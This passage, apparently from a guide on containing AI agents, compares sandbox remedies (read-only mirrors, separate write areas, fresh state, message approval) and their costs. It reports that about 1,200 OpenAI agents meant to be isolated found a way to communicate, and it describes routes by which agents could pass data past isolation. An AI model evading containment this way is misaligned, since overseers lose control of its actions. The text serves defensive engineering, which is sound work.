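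A marker test also uses services only in ordinary ways, so it can miss a flaw that a capable agent may find and use to do something the permissions forbid. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI described its changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-written or other untrusted code, and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in place when nobody is using them. It also redesigned its networks so that compromising one workload or service should not be enough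 to reach the internet or other internal networks. After METR's report, TechCentral.ie reported that OpenAI also planned to create more isolated sandboxes.

OpenAI is also investing in models that continuously test these boundaries with simulated attacks. Such tests can find flaws that a marker would miss, though they can't prove that none remain. The company says meeting the new standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of its workloads were still paused because engineers had not yet moved them to the new environments.

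Logs can reveal some activity that tests miss. In the TanStack attack, two jobs published malicious packages, and the build system recorded both jobs as failed. SLSA says an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have shortened the exposure by hours. The company in the example could set an alert for any attempt by the tester to write to the package cache.

### What the remedies cost

Each of the following remedies closes a different kind of route.

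| Remedy | Speed | Storage | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mirror | Fast for packages already in the mirror | One copy for all sandboxes | Someone has to add new packages |
| Separate write areas | Agents may repeat each other's work | Duplicate files | The operator maintains rules for each area |
| Fresh state for each run | Slower start, and more downloads | Little left between runs | Agents lose their notes and unfinished work |
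| Approval before messages leave a machine | Messages wait for a person | No extra space | Interrupts users and stalls unattended work |

A read-only mirror works well for the package cache. A script outside the sandboxes downloads approved packages, and the agents can only read them. The script should run on a schedule or when a person requests a package. If the mirror downloads whatever an agent requests, the tester can add packages that the fixer will see, even though neither agent has write access.

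Sometimes an agent has to save files that it will need again. Nx's *Can you trust your build cache* describes how Nx's product combines the first two remedies. Builds of unreviewed code can read the trusted cache, which keeps them fast, but their results go to a separate area that trusted builds never read. The tester could work the same way. The fixer would then have to rebuild anything that only the tester had built, and if both built the same 2 GB of files, the company would store 4 GB.

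Fresh state means starting each run in a new sandbox and deleting it afterwards. This prevents the tester from leaving a file in its own sandbox for a later run, in line with Lampson's rule that a confined program should have no memory. Docker says a traditional virtual machine takes 30 to 60 seconds to start and uses about 4 GB of memory, so at 40 runs a day, start-up alone would take 20 to 40 minutes. It says its own microVMs start in seconds once the first download is complete. Each run may also have to download its packages again, although a nearby mirror shortens this. Deleting the sandbox doesn't clear the bucket or the vendor account, so the operator has to restrict or clear those separately.

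Requiring user approval suits messages that are rare but sometimes necessary. In Claude Code, the setting `isolatePeerMachines` makes the harness ask the user before `SendMessage` reaches a session on another machine, even in `bypassPermissions` mode. A project's settings file can turn this requirement on but can't turn it off if the operator has turned it on elsewhere. The operator should therefore set it in a file that the agent can't edit. The setting doesn't cover messages between sessions on the same machine, or files that an agent uploads to a bucket.

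If the log reader and the fixer never need the vendor's relay, the operator can avoid these approvals by giving each session an API key instead of the claude.ai login that the relay requires.
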